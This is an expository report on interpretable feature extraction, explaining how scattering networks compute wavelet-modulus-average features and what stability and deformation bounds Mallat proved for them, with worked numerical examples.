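# Mathematically Transparent Deep Feature Extractors: What Can Be Traced, Proved and Explained

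## What makes a feature extractor mathematically transparent?

A feature extractor is a function that takes an input, such as a sound recording or a photograph, and returns a list of numbers, called features, which a simpler model uses to make a decision. Raw pixels are poor features for a simple model because two photographs of the same cat can differ at every pixel. Good features change little between those two photographs and a lot between a cat and a dog. In *Analysis of Time-Frequency Scattering Transforms*, Czaja and Li (2016) describe an extractor as a map between two spaces, each with a notion of distance. An effective extractor shrinks distances within a class and stretches distances between classes. A map that returns zero for every input shrinks all distances, so it cannot separate the classes.

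Engineers can design features by hand, or a network can learn them from examples together with the rule that uses them. Learned features are usually more accurate, but nobody can say in advance what they will be. An extractor is mathematically transparent to the extent that we can determine its computation, its parameters and some of its properties mathematically, without experimenting on the trained system. We may know some of these without knowing the others.

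### Features, filters and layers

A filter is a short list of numbers that slides along a signal. At each position one multiplies the filter's numbers by the signal values beneath them and adds up the products. This operation is convolution, and for a signal x and a filter w its formula is

(x ∗ w)[n] = Σₖ w[k] · x[n − k].

With the two-number filter w = (1, −1), the output at position n is x[n] − x[n−1], the difference between a value and its left neighbour. Here is what the filter does to five short signals:

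| Signal | Filter output | Average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step: 2 2 2 6 6 6 | 0 0 4 0 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shifted step: 2 2 2 2 6 6 | 0 0 0 4 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bump: 2 2 6 6 2 2 | 0 4 0 −4 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Ramp: 2 3 4 5 6 6 | 1 1 1 1 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Flat: 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter responds only where the signal changes, and when the step moves one place to the right, the response moves with it. Averaging over positions then removes the dependence on place. But plain averaging also makes the bump look like the flat signal, because its rise and its fall cancel. Taking the absolute value, or modulus, before averaging prevents this. (Deep-learning software usually leaves out the reversal of the filter that the minus sign in n − k implies, as Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, point out. For this filter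 that would only flip the sign of the output.)

The modulus is a non-linearity because its output for a sum of two inputs need not equal the sum of its outputs for each input. Many trained networks instead use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A deep network needs a non-linearity between its filters because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step.

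A layer combines a linear step with a non-linearity. In Berner and colleagues' general form, it computes ρ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b a list of offsets and ρ the non-linearity. Convolution is a special case in which W is restricted. An unrestricted matrix that turns six numbers into five has 30 entries that can all differ, whereas the difference filter's matrix repeats two numbers in every row and has zeros elsewhere. A convolutional network applies many filters in each layer, often shrinks the feature maps by averaging or dropping positions, and passes them to the next layer.

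The last stage is often a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and an offset, and decides by the sign of the total. With a weight of 5 on the last column of the table and an offset of −2, the step scores 5 × 0.8 − 2 = 2 and the flat signal scores −2, so a positive score means the signal contains a change.

### Why a trained network is opaque

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every intermediate number for any input, even when the network has a hundred layers. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from this situation in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and training then sets millions of weights. Even with this complete description, Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who could say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing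 to the weights.

Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty of understanding neural networks to a lack of compressibility. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player can avoid losing by following just three rules. Nobody has found a similarly short list for Go. In most of the work they reviewed, networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not be compressed below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed versions were no easier to read. They trace this to the world that the networks describe, where no general principle would let anyone derive facts such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by clowns.

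Part of this argument describes how practitioners felt in 2019. The paper allows that someone may yet find a compact language for describing trained networks, and proposes testing such a language by using it to write a powerful network directly, without training. Transparent extractors could also still be possible under this argument. If the incompressible part is knowledge about particular objects, the part that concerns how signals in general shift, stretch and oscillate might be short enough to write by hand.

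Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity means that we do not know which real-world patterns the finished function encodes. Learning opacity means that we do not understand how the weights evolved during training, even if we ran the training ourselves. Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to properties that training shares with complex systems in nature, namely feedback and sensitivity to the starting weights and training data. Because these properties are part of how networks learn, some of the opacity may be irreducible. An extractor with prescribed filters avoids learning opacity in those filters because they were not trained, but it may still have prediction opacity.

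### Four kinds of knowledge

The last column of the table is a feature simple enough to know completely, and complete knowledge of it has four parts.

- The formula is the computation itself: average |x[n] − x[n−1]| over all positions.
- The reason for the parameter values explains why the filter is (1, −1) and not, for instance, (1, −0.7). The two numbers sum to zero, so constant stretches produce no response.
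- Proved properties hold for every input, or for every input of a stated class. Adding a constant to the whole signal leaves this feature unchanged. Disturbing each value by at most ε changes the feature by at most 2ε, because each difference moves by at most 2ε and the modulus never enlarges a change.
- The meaning is what an output implies about the input. A feature value of 0.8 means that neighbouring values differ by 0.8 on average. It leaves open whether the signal made one jump of 4 or climbed gently, since the step and the ramp both give 0.8.

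In larger systems the four come apart:

| | Formula | Reason for parameter values | Proved properties | Meaning of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed filter bank | Known | Stated by the designer | Many, before any data | Clear for a single filter |
| Trained convolutional network | Known | Training reduced the error | Those that hold for any weights | Partly clear in the first layer, obscure above |
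| Linear model with thousands of inputs | Known | Solves a stated optimisation problem | Exact effect of any change to the input | Weights can mislead |

Gabor filters are a standard hand-designed bank. Each is a wave under a bell-shaped envelope, so it responds to one frequency near one place and, in images, to one orientation. Czaja and Li give a biological reason for choosing them, which is that such functions model simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Weber (2021), in *On Interpreting Sonar Waveforms via the Scattering Transform*, explains the role of one parameter in the closely related Morlet wavelet. As it increases, the wavelet measures an event's frequency more precisely but locates the event less precisely. It can also be proved that if the squared strengths of the filters add up to 1 at every frequency, the energies of their outputs add up to exactly the energy of the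 input, so the bank as a whole loses nothing. Filter banks become harder to interpret when they are part of a deeper network. Weber notes that the filters of the scattering transform, a network of fixed wavelet filters, have a rich set of interpretations, unlike those of a trained network, but that non-linearities, subsampling and averaging bring some ambiguity back.

Trained convolutional networks can be partly interpreted. *Deep learning for computational biology* reports that when Krizhevsky and colleagues displayed the first-layer weights of a trained image network, they saw colour blobs, edges at various orientations and Gabor-like filters. These are roughly the filters that engineers design by hand. The weights of higher layers are harder to interpret because their inputs are no longer pixels. Some properties of trained networks can also be proved. For example, shifting a convolution's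 input shifts its output, at least away from the borders, but this is true for any weights and so cannot distinguish a trained network from a random one.

A linear model has only one weight per input, but interpreting those weights also requires the data. Suppose that one sensor records a signal plus interference, s + d, and another records only the interference, d. The best weights are 1 and −1, because subtraction leaves s. Anyone who reads weights as importance will wrongly conclude that the second sensor carries the signal. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned neuroscientists that a model that decodes brain activity can put non-zero weights on channels that are independent of the process under study. Their remedy, which the EEG study *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated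 with theta and beta oscillations* applies, is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. If s and d are independent with variance 1, that matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first sensor carries the signal.

### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

The best-known vocabulary for such distinctions comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton criticizes the habit of calling linear models interpretable and deep networks uninterpretable without saying in what sense, and he separates three notions.

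*Simulatability* means that a person can work through the whole model's calculations in reasonable time, given the input and the parameters. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, although this requires a suitable penalty on the weights when there are more inputs than examples. No comparable guarantee existed for deep networks.

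By these standards, a linear model with thousands of inputs has algorithmic transparency but not simulatability. Lipton remarks that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a sufficiently large linear model. Decomposability is also fragile. For example, the weight a flu-risk model gives to vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

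In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how well 3,800 people could simulate linear models that priced New York apartments. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the models used either two inputs or eight, and their coefficients were either visible or hidden. People guessed the model's output most accurately when they saw two coefficients and least accurately when they saw eight. Those who saw eight did worse even than those who saw none, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Visible coefficients also made people less likely to correct the model's large errors on unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, but this effect nearly disappeared when the screen pointed out what was unusual. The participants were laypeople, and engineers could presumably handle more than eight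 coefficients. They could not handle thousands, so practically no extractor that works on real images, whether prescribed or learned, is small enough for a person to simulate.

The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has since shifted. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to the procedure by which a finished model generates its output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does much the same. Read literally, that definition would count nearly every neural network as algorithmically transparent, because it requires little more than the formula. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) goes further and nests the notions, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not fit Lipton's meaning, because a three-line rule found by a haphazard search is easy to simulate, but its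 learning procedure guarantees nothing. From here on, this report uses the term in Lipton's sense.

In terms of the four kinds of knowledge, simulatability limits the size of the formula, decomposability mostly requires its parts to have meaning, and algorithmic transparency partly explains why the parameters have their values. None of the three covers proved properties of the output, such as a bound on how far the features move when the input shifts. The mathematical literature on feature extractors mainly supplies such properties. Lipton also observes that linear models often need heavily engineered features to compete with deep networks and lose decomposability in the process. The same problem applies to any linear classifier on top of an extractor, because its weights are only as readable as the features they multiply.

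### Generic and specific algorithmic interpretability

A more recent distinction is between mathematical explanations of an architecture and of a trained network. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) call an interpretation *generic* if it applies to every network of a given architecture, whatever its weights, and *specific* if it depends on a network's particular weights and relates them to explicit operations.

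Their main examples of the generic kind come from unrolling, which turns the successive steps of an iterative algorithm into the layers of a network. One such step compares the input with a stored dictionary of patterns, discards weak matches and shrinks the rest. With a threshold of 1, a match of strength 3 becomes 2 and a match of strength 0.5 becomes 0. Whatever patterns training puts in the dictionary, the layer is still a step toward describing the input with a few of them, though this doesn't explain which patterns training produces or why. The architecture matches an algorithm that people understand, but the trained weights may not, a discrepancy Zhang and colleagues call the *algorithmic alignment gap*.

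Experiments on small networks suggest that knowing a network's task and type is not enough to know which algorithm it has learned. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines networks trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around, as when five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Some had learned the "Clock", an algorithm that earlier researchers had reverse-engineered. Others used a different one, the "Pizza", or something more complicated, and some ran several copies of an algorithm in parallel.

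There are two ways to get a specific interpretation. Mechanistic interpretability starts from a trained network and tries to recover its algorithm, which is how researchers found the Pizza algorithm. Zhang and colleagues work in the opposite direction, setting the initial weights so that the network computes exactly a scattering transform and then limiting how far training may move them. The specific interpretation is exact at the start but holds only approximately after training. The distance the weights have moved measures the change in their values, which is not the same as a change in meaning.

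### Three routes

Researchers have tried to build in transparency at three places. The most thorough approach is to specify the filters in advance, as the scattering transform does. The designer then knows the reason for every filter value and can prove properties of the features before seeing any data, but the filters cannot adapt to the task.

Another approach derives the architecture from a stated objective and sets the weights by training. Examples include unrolled networks and white-box transformers. White-box transformers are versions of the architecture behind today's language models in which each block carries out a step towards a compact representation of the data. The objective explains the form of each layer, so the interpretation initially applies to any network with that architecture.

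The remaining route keeps the ordinary training objective and learned weights but changes the algebra of the layer. In a bilinear layer, each output is the product of two linear functions of the input, with no other non-linearity. This product can always be multiplied out, as in (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². The weights alone therefore determine exactly how much each pair of inputs contributes to each output, for all input values. Why training produced those weights remains as obscure as in any other network.

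## How does a scattering network compute its features?

The scattering transform is a network of fixed filters that repeats a short sequence of operations: filter the signal with wavelets, take the modulus of each response, and average. The simple feature worked out above, the average of |x[n] − x[n−1]|, follows the same sequence with the filter (1, −1) in place of a wavelet. That feature gave 0.8 for both a step and a ramp. To tell them apart, we can go back to the moduli before averaging, filter them again with (1, −1), and take the modulus and the average once more:

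| Signal | First modulus | Average | Second modulus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step: 2 2 2 6 6 6 | 0 0 4 0 0 | 0.8 | 0 4 4 0 | 2 |
| Ramp: 2 3 4 5 6 6 | 1 1 1 1 0 | 0.8 | 0 0 0 1 | 0.25 |

The first average discards the difference between a jump and a gradual climb, and the second pass recovers it. A scattering network does the same with many more and better filters.

Mallat (2011) defined the scattering transform and proved its main properties in *Group Invariant Scattering*. Bruna and Mallat (2012) developed it for images in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, and Andén and Mallat (2013) developed it for sound in *Deep Scattering Spectrum*.

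### Filtering with wavelets

A wavelet is a short wave that fades out on both sides and whose values add up to zero. The designer starts from one wavelet and makes the others by stretching it. Doubling the length halves the frequency to which the wavelet responds. For images, the designer also rotates each wavelet to several orientations. Bruna and Mallat use the Morlet wavelet in their classification experiments:

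ψ(u) = C₁ (exp(iξ·u) − C₂) exp(−|u|² / 2σ²)

Here u is the position, ξ sets the frequency and direction of the wave, and σ sets the width of the bell-shaped envelope around it. The constant C₂ makes the values add up to zero, and C₁ sets the overall size.

The real part of the complex factor exp(iξ·u) is a cosine wave, and its imaginary part is a sine wave, the same wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Filtering therefore gives two numbers at every position: a, the match with the cosine ripple, and b, the match with the sine ripple. The modulus √(a² + b²) is the strength of the ripple near that position, and the phase, the angle of the point (a, b), gives the location of the crests. In *How to quantify fields or textures?*, Cheng and Ménard (2021) describe the modulus as an estimate of how strongly a wavelet-like feature is present, but not of its precise position.

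Cheng and Ménard also explain why the waves have to be short. The classical alternative is the Fourier transform, which compares the signal with sine waves that never fade out. The modulus of such a comparison is the same number at every position, so a second layer would have nothing left to analyse. A wavelet's modulus still varies from place to place. (Short waves also make the features more stable when the input is slightly warped.)

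### Why the network takes the modulus

Averaging a wavelet response directly would produce nothing useful, because the sum of x ∗ ψ over all positions equals the sum of x times the sum of ψ, and the sum of ψ is zero. With a finite averaging window, the average is only roughly zero, but it approaches zero as the window grows relative to the wavelength. The bump in the earlier table of short signals averaged to zero for the same reason.

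Shifting a signal multiplies each of its frequency components by a phase factor, and only the component at frequency zero, the mean, always stays the same. As Cheng and Ménard point out, the mean is therefore the only linear descriptor that shifts do not change, and wavelets remove the mean. Any other shift-invariant information has to come from a non-linear step.

Bruna and Mallat derive the modulus from requirements on the non-linearity. It must commute with warping, so that warping the signal before or after it gives the same result. It must also preserve the signal's total energy and never increase the distance between two signals. Under a mild smoothness condition, the modulus is the only operation that meets these requirements, up to a constant phase factor.

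In practice, the modulus is less essential than this derivation implies. Replacing it with the rectifier used in ordinary networks gives nearly the same averaged features, up to a factor of 2, according to *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (Mallat, 2016).

The modulus works best on complex-valued responses. A real wavelet turns a steady tone of 100 cycles per second into another wave of the same frequency. The absolute value of that wave pulses 200 times per second and has a sharp corner at each zero crossing. A complex wavelet turns the tone into a point that moves around a circle 100 times per second, and the modulus is the circle's constant radius. If the tone gets louder and softer, the radius grows and shrinks with it. The modulus replaces a fast oscillation with its slowly varying envelope, much as an AM radio receiver recovers speech from a carrier wave.

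### Averaging and what it discards

The network averages the modulus by convolving it with a smooth bump φ whose values add up to 1 and whose width is about 2^J samples or pixels. The result hardly changes when the input shifts by much less than 2^J. Since neighbouring averages are almost equal, the network can keep just one value every 2^J positions. Averaging over the whole signal instead discards position completely and leaves one number for each filter.

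Engineers had used similar features long before the scattering transform. Bruna and Mallat relate the first layer to SIFT, an image descriptor that adds up the strengths of brightness changes in eight directions. Andén and Mallat relate it to the mel spectrum, which measures a sound's energy in a series of frequency bands. Such features dominated image, speech and music recognition until 2010, according to Mallat's 2016 review. Because averaging discards so much information, engineers computed them only over small windows, such as 50 milliseconds of sound or 16 × 16 pixels, which are too small to capture large structures.

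Andén and Mallat illustrate the loss with two notes, at 600 Hz and 675 Hz, played first together as a chord and then one after the other. With an averaging window of about half a second, the first-layer features of the two versions are very similar, since both contain the same notes. But the moduli before averaging differ. When the notes sound together, they interfere, so the strength in the band around 600 Hz rises and falls 75 times per second, the difference between the two frequencies. Filtering the modulus at 75 Hz gives a large response for the chord, which disappears when the notes are played separately.

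This is why the next layer takes the un-averaged modulus as its input. Bruna and Mallat note that, for suitable wavelets, the un-averaged moduli determine the original signal up to a constant factor. Discarding the phases therefore loses little information, and most of the loss comes from the averaging. The next layer applies wavelets to the variations that averaging removes, takes the modulus again so that they do not cancel when averaged, and averages the result. This second average also loses information, some of which a third layer could recover.

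### Formulas and paths

If λ₁ and λ₂ label the wavelets of the first and second layers, the coefficients are:

- order zero: S₀ = x ∗ φ
- order one: S₁(λ₁) = |x ∗ ψ_λ₁| ∗ φ
- order two: S₂(λ₁, λ₂) = ||x ∗ ψ_λ₁| ∗ ψ_λ₂| ∗ φ

Each label stands for a frequency in sound, or for a scale and an orientation in images. A coefficient's path is its sequence of labels, and its order is the length of that path. Order-zero coefficients have an empty path and are local averages of the input. To extend a path by one label, the network filters the last unaveraged modulus with the next wavelet and takes the modulus again. The feature vector contains the averages from all orders, whereas a standard convolutional network usually passes on only the output of its last layer.

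The order of the labels matters. The path (100 Hz, 5 Hz) measures how strongly the 100 Hz content of a sound fluctuates five times per second. The path (5 Hz, 100 Hz) would measure 100 Hz fluctuations in the strength of the 5 Hz content, which are almost absent because the envelope of a wave changes more slowly than the wave itself. Implementations therefore compute only paths on which each wavelet is slower, or larger, than the one before. *The Shape of Eccentricity* (2026) follows the same rule for gravitational-wave signals, so that the second wavelet measures changes over longer times than the first. Bruna and Mallat found that such paths of up to three steps hold about 99% of the energy of ordinary photographs.

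The paths in a scattering network form a tree. Each feature map is computed from just one earlier map, so its path shows every step that produced it. In a standard convolutional network, each map usually combines all the maps of the previous layer. Cheng and Ménard point out a drawback of the tree structure, which is that a second-order coefficient can only measure interactions between frequencies within the band of its first wavelet. Sharp features such as edges contain a wide range of frequencies, and no single band captures all of them.

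### A 100 Hz tone with varying loudness

The whole computation can be done by hand for a 100 Hz tone whose loudness varies five times per second, an effect that musicians call tremolo:

x(t) = (1 + 0.5 cos(2π·5t)) cos(2π·100t)

The loudness factor moves between 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying out the product gives the same signal as a sum of three steady tones, one at 100 Hz with strength 1 and two at 95 and 105 Hz with strength 0.25 each. The first filter must let all three through. With eight wavelets per octave (a doubling of frequency), as Andén and Mallat use for sound, the band around 100 Hz is about 100/8 = 12.5 Hz wide, just wide enough for all three.

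To keep the numbers simple, suppose that each filter treats all frequencies in its band equally and returns the analytic signal, which is the complex signal that has the original as its real part and contains only positive frequencies. The analytic signal of cos(2π·100t) is exp(2πi·100t). The steps are then as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Filter the input at 100 Hz | (1 + 0.5 cos(2π·5t)) exp(2πi·100t) |
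| Take the modulus | 1 + 0.5 cos(2π·5t) |
| Average: first-order coefficient | **1** |
| Filter the un-averaged modulus at 5 Hz | 0.5 exp(2πi·5t) |
| Take the modulus | 0.5 |
| Average: second-order coefficient | **0.5** |

Averaging right after the first filter would have given zero. After the modulus, the average is 1 if the window covers a whole number of 0.2-second loudness cycles, and very nearly 1 for any smooth window much longer than one cycle. The 5 Hz filter removes the constant 1 and keeps the fluctuation. The second modulus is constant, so applying a third wavelet gives zero, as do all longer paths along this branch.

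Shifting the phase of the tone by an angle α multiplies the output of the first filter by exp(iα), which has modulus 1, so every later row stays the same. If we shift the phase of the envelope by β, the first modulus becomes 1 + 0.5 cos(2π·5t + β), whose average is still 1. The second filter then returns 0.5 exp(i(2π·5t + β)), whose modulus is still 0.5.

A steady tone with the same average loudness would also have a first-order coefficient of 1, but its second-order coefficient would be 0. Doubling the volume of the tremolo doubles both coefficients, so their ratio remains 0.5, the depth of the tremolo. For this reason, Andén and Mallat divide each second-order coefficient by its first-order coefficient. They scale their filters differently, so their values for this signal would differ from 1 and 0.5 by constant factors. *Extended playing techniques* (2018), a study of musical instrument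 recognition, also interprets second-order coefficients as measuring amplitude modulation at frequency λ₂ in the band around λ₁.

A few coefficients are not enough to identify the cause of a fluctuation. Suppose a sound consists of two steady tones, one at 100 Hz with strength 1 and one at 105 Hz with strength 0.5. Their interference makes the combined sound rise and fall in loudness five times per second. The same two paths then give about 1.06 and 0.48 if the second filter blocks 10 Hz. These values are close to those of the tremolo, although neither tone changes in loudness.

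### How many coefficients there are

For images with J scales and L orientations, the number of channels follows from the number of allowed paths. Order zero has one channel. Order one has JL, because any scale can go with any orientation. Order two has J(J−1)/2 pairs of scales in which the second is larger, and each of the two wavelets can have any of the L orientations. A one-channel image therefore has

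1 + JL + L²J(J−1)/2

channels. With J = 4 and L = 6, this is 1 + 24 + 216 = 241.

In *Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks*, Cotter and Kingsbury (2017) use these settings for colour images. They keep the three colour channels only at order zero and compute the higher orders on a greyscale version, because the human eye is far less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness. This gives 3 + 24 + 216 = 243 channels. Their images have 64 × 64 pixels, and keeping one value every 2⁴ = 16 pixels leaves a 4 × 4 grid. Each image becomes 4 × 4 × 243 = 3,888 numbers, compared with 12,288 in the original. Treating the three colours separately would give 3 × 241 = 723 channels and nearly as many numbers as the original image.

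Higher orders require computing many more channels. Order m adds L^m channels for every choice of m scales out of J, so a third order would add 6³ × 4 = 864 channels to the 243. Cotter and Kingsbury report diminishing returns beyond the second order for natural images, and most implementations stop at order two.

Averaging over orientations makes the description much smaller. For a 256 × 256 image with seven scales, Cheng and Ménard average over all positions and orientations and get 1 + 7 + 21 = 29 numbers. These no longer describe shapes, which depend on angles. Keeping the angle between the two wavelets of each second-order path preserves some information about shape, but requires 21 × L second-order numbers instead of 21.

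For sound, the number of coefficients depends on the number of wavelets per octave, Q₁ in the first layer and Q₂ in the second. Andén and Mallat estimate about Q₁ log₂N first-order and Q₁Q₂(log₂N)²/2 second-order coefficients for a window of N samples. With Q₁ = 8 and Q₂ = 1, the estimate for a window of 8,192 samples is 104 + 676 = 780 coefficients.

The computation is fast because envelopes vary slowly and so need fewer samples than the original signal. *Kymatio*, a widely used software package (Andreux, Angles and colleagues, 2018), therefore downsamples the intermediate results. It also finishes each branch of the tree before starting the next, so it keeps fewer intermediate signals in memory at once.

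### What the designer still chooses

No filter value comes from training, but the designer has to make several decisions. The examples in this table come from Bruna and Mallat's work on images and Andén and Mallat's work on sound:

| Choice | What it changes | Images | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet family | The shape of the ripple that each filter matches | Morlet | Morlet |
| Wavelets per octave | How finely the filters divide the frequencies | 1 | 8 in the first layer, usually 1 in the second |
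| Orientations | How finely the filters divide the directions | 6 | None |
| Averaging length | How large a shift the features ignore | 2^J pixels | Below 1.5 seconds |
| Highest order | How often the network repeats the sequence | 2 | 2 |

The wavelet family depends on the data. Kymatio uses Morlet wavelets for sounds and images, but for three-dimensional data such as electron densities it uses solid harmonic wavelets, which come from the mathematics of atomic orbitals. Some families also restrict other choices, such as the number of orientations, which is fixed at six for Cotter and Kingsbury's wavelets.

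The number of wavelets per octave sets the trade-off between precision in frequency and in time that Weber described for the Morlet wavelet. Andén and Mallat use one wavelet per octave in the second layer because this makes the wavelets short, which suits sudden events such as the attack of a note. They add that music with tremolo may need more wavelets per octave.

The longer the averaging window, the more reason there is to compute the second order. In speech recordings, Andén and Mallat found that the second order's share of the signal energy grew from about 5% with a 23-millisecond window to 53% with a 370-millisecond window. In the usual image version, J also sets the size of the largest wavelet, so increasing it adds larger patterns to the description but makes their positions less precise.

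The designer also decides what to feed into the network. *WaveScat* (2026), a study of detecting faked speech, applies the one-dimensional transform to the raw sound wave and the two-dimensional transform to time-frequency representations, which it treats like images. Even with the same wavelet formula, a path describes fluctuations of loudness in the first case and patterns across time and frequency in the second.

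Knowledge of the task can settle some of these questions. In *Bayesian Scattering*, Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026) note that ignoring rotation makes sense for predicting the properties of a molecule, whose orientation is arbitrary, but not for reading digits, where a rotated 6 looks like a 9. The numbers of scales and orientations are harder to derive this way, and they suggest choosing them in the same way as the predictive model's settings. One option is the values that make the training data most probable, though they warn that this can overfit when there are many features. Training data can therefore influence even a fixed extractor, but only through a few whole numbers whose effect on the filters is known in advance.

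## What can be proved about the features before any data are seen?

Mallat proved limits on how far a scattering network's features can move when noise is added to a signal, or when the signal is shifted or slightly warped. Knowing these limits doesn't require training or testing the network. They hold for whole classes of signals, so they also apply to recordings not yet made.

All of these results compare sizes. The size ‖x‖ of a signal is the square root of its energy, the sum of its squared values, so the signal (3, 4) has size 5. The size ‖Sx‖ of a set of scattering features is computed the same way from the coefficients at every path and position. The distance between two signals, or between two sets of features, is the size of their difference.

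### Added noise

The scattering transform is non-expansive, which means that for any two signals x and y

‖Sx − Sy‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

If y is x plus some noise, the features move by at most the size of the noise.

The proof follows the network layer by layer. Filters whose squared strengths add up to 1 at every frequency preserve energy, including that of the difference x − y, so the filter bank preserves the distance between the signals x and y. The modulus cannot increase this distance, because ||a| − |b|| ≤ |a − b|. For example, 3 and −4 are 7 apart, but their moduli are only 1 apart. Each layer therefore puts part of the squared distance it receives into the averaged outputs and passes on at most the remainder. However many layers there are, the squared distances between their outputs add up to at most the squared distance between x and y.

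The filters don't have to preserve energy exactly for the features to be non-expansive. For the Morlet wavelets in Bruna and Mallat's experiments, the filters' squared strengths at each frequency add up to between 0.75 and 1. The features are still non-expansive because the sum never exceeds 1, but each layer can lose up to a quarter of the energy it receives.

### Shifts

Filtering and the modulus both commute with shifts: moving the input by c moves every intermediate signal by c. The only step that reduces the effect of the shift is the final averaging over a window of width 2^J. Moving a smooth window by a small fraction of its width hardly changes the average, and Mallat turns this into the bound

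‖S x_c − S x‖ ≤ C · 2^(−J) · |c| · ‖Ux‖,

where x_c is the shifted signal, C is a constant that depends on the filters, and ‖Ux‖ is the combined size of all signals in the network before averaging. No layer has more energy than the input, so in a network that stops at order two ‖Ux‖ is at most √3 ‖x‖. Each increase of J by one then halves the bound.

With infinitely many orders, ‖Ux‖ can grow with J. Mallat shows that for signals that are not too rough, it grows only about as fast as √J. The factor 2^(−J) shrinks much faster than that, so the change in the features goes to zero as J grows. An approximation argument extends this result to every signal of finite energy. With a finite window, the features are only approximately invariant.

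### Why the Fourier transform fails when the signal is warped

Shift invariance alone is easy to get. A shift changes only the phases of a signal's Fourier components, so the moduli of those components are exactly shift-invariant without any averaging.

They fail when different parts of the signal move by different amounts, as happens when two people write the same digit. The warped signal is x_τ(u) = x(u − τ(u)), where τ(u) is the displacement at position u. The slope of the displacement, ∇τ, matters most. It measures how much the displacement changes from one point to the next, so a constant shift has slope 0 and a 1% stretch has slope 0.01. Ideally, the features would change by at most a constant times ‖x‖ times the largest slope.

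No constant works for the Fourier modulus. Mallat's counterexample is a short burst of a wave at frequency ξ. Stretching it by a small fraction s moves its peak in the spectrum from ξ to (1 − s)ξ. The peak moves by sξ, which can be large even if s is tiny, provided that the frequency is high enough. Here is what a 1% stretch does to two bursts whose peaks are both 10 Hz wide:

| | Burst at 100 Hz | Burst at 5,000 Hz |
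|---|---|---|
| Peak moves by | 1 Hz | 50 Hz |
| Old and new Fourier peaks | Overlap almost completely | Do not overlap |
| Width of the wavelet band there, with 8 wavelets per octave | 12.5 Hz | 625 Hz |
| Movement as a share of the band | 8% | 8% |

For the high burst, the Fourier moduli before and after the stretch do not overlap, so they are as far apart as those of two unrelated sounds. At 50,000 Hz, a stretch of 0.1% would have the same effect. The wavelet bands avoid this because they widen in proportion to frequency, so the same stretch moves every component by the same fraction of its band.

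Bruna and Mallat show that another simple way to make a signal shift-invariant has the same weakness. This method moves a reference point in the signal, such as the location of the largest filter response, to the origin. For any choice of reference point, the distance between two signals centred this way is at least a fixed fraction of the distance between their Fourier moduli, so the centred signals are also unstable at high frequencies. Another drawback of the Fourier modulus is that it can be the same for very different signals, such as a single click and a steadily rising tone, which both have a constant modulus.

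### Mallat's deformation bound

For a network with m layers of output (three if it stops at order two), Mallat proved that

‖S x_τ − S x‖ ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · K(τ),

where K(τ) measures the size of the warp and is the sum of three terms:

- the largest displacement divided by the window width 2^J
- the largest slope, multiplied by a logarithm that compares the range of the displacements with the slope (or by 1 if the logarithm is smaller)
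- the largest second derivative of τ, which measures how abruptly the slope changes.

The slope must not exceed 1/2, which keeps the warp from folding the signal over itself.

Suppose a warp shifts the pixels in a row by up to one pixel to either side, in a wave that repeats every 100 pixels. The largest slope is 2π/100 ≈ 0.063 and the logarithm is ln(2/0.063) ≈ 3.5. With a window of 32 pixels, the three terms are 0.031, 0.217 and 0.004, or about 0.25 in total. A window of 128 pixels reduces the first term to 0.008 and leaves the others unchanged, so widening the window reduces the effect of shifting the image but not of distorting it. Mallat gives no value for C, so we can use the bound to see how the limit changes with the warp, the window and the number of layers, but not to calculate how far this row's features will move.

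The proof compares warping a signal before computing its features with warping the features afterwards. If both gave the same result, only the averaged outputs would be displaced, and the first term accounts for this displacement. The modulus commutes with warping because it acts on each position separately. Wavelet filters only approximately commute with warping, because a filter combines values from a neighbourhood and the warp changes distances within it. The hardest part of the proof shows that this mismatch, summed over all wavelets, is no larger than the other two terms. The factor m appears because each layer filters again and can add the same error.

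Features should be stable to warps, which is a weaker requirement than invariance. Bruna and Mallat point out that one can gradually deform a 1 into a 7, so features that ignored all warps would confuse the two digits. Mallat also proves that when a signal x is stretched by a fraction s, its features change by at least s/2 times ‖x‖, because stretching changes the signal's energy and the features preserve energy. When the displacement is small compared with the window, the features respond to it almost linearly. One can then estimate the displacement at each point from the features before and after by solving a set of linear equations, for instance to track motion between two frames of a video.

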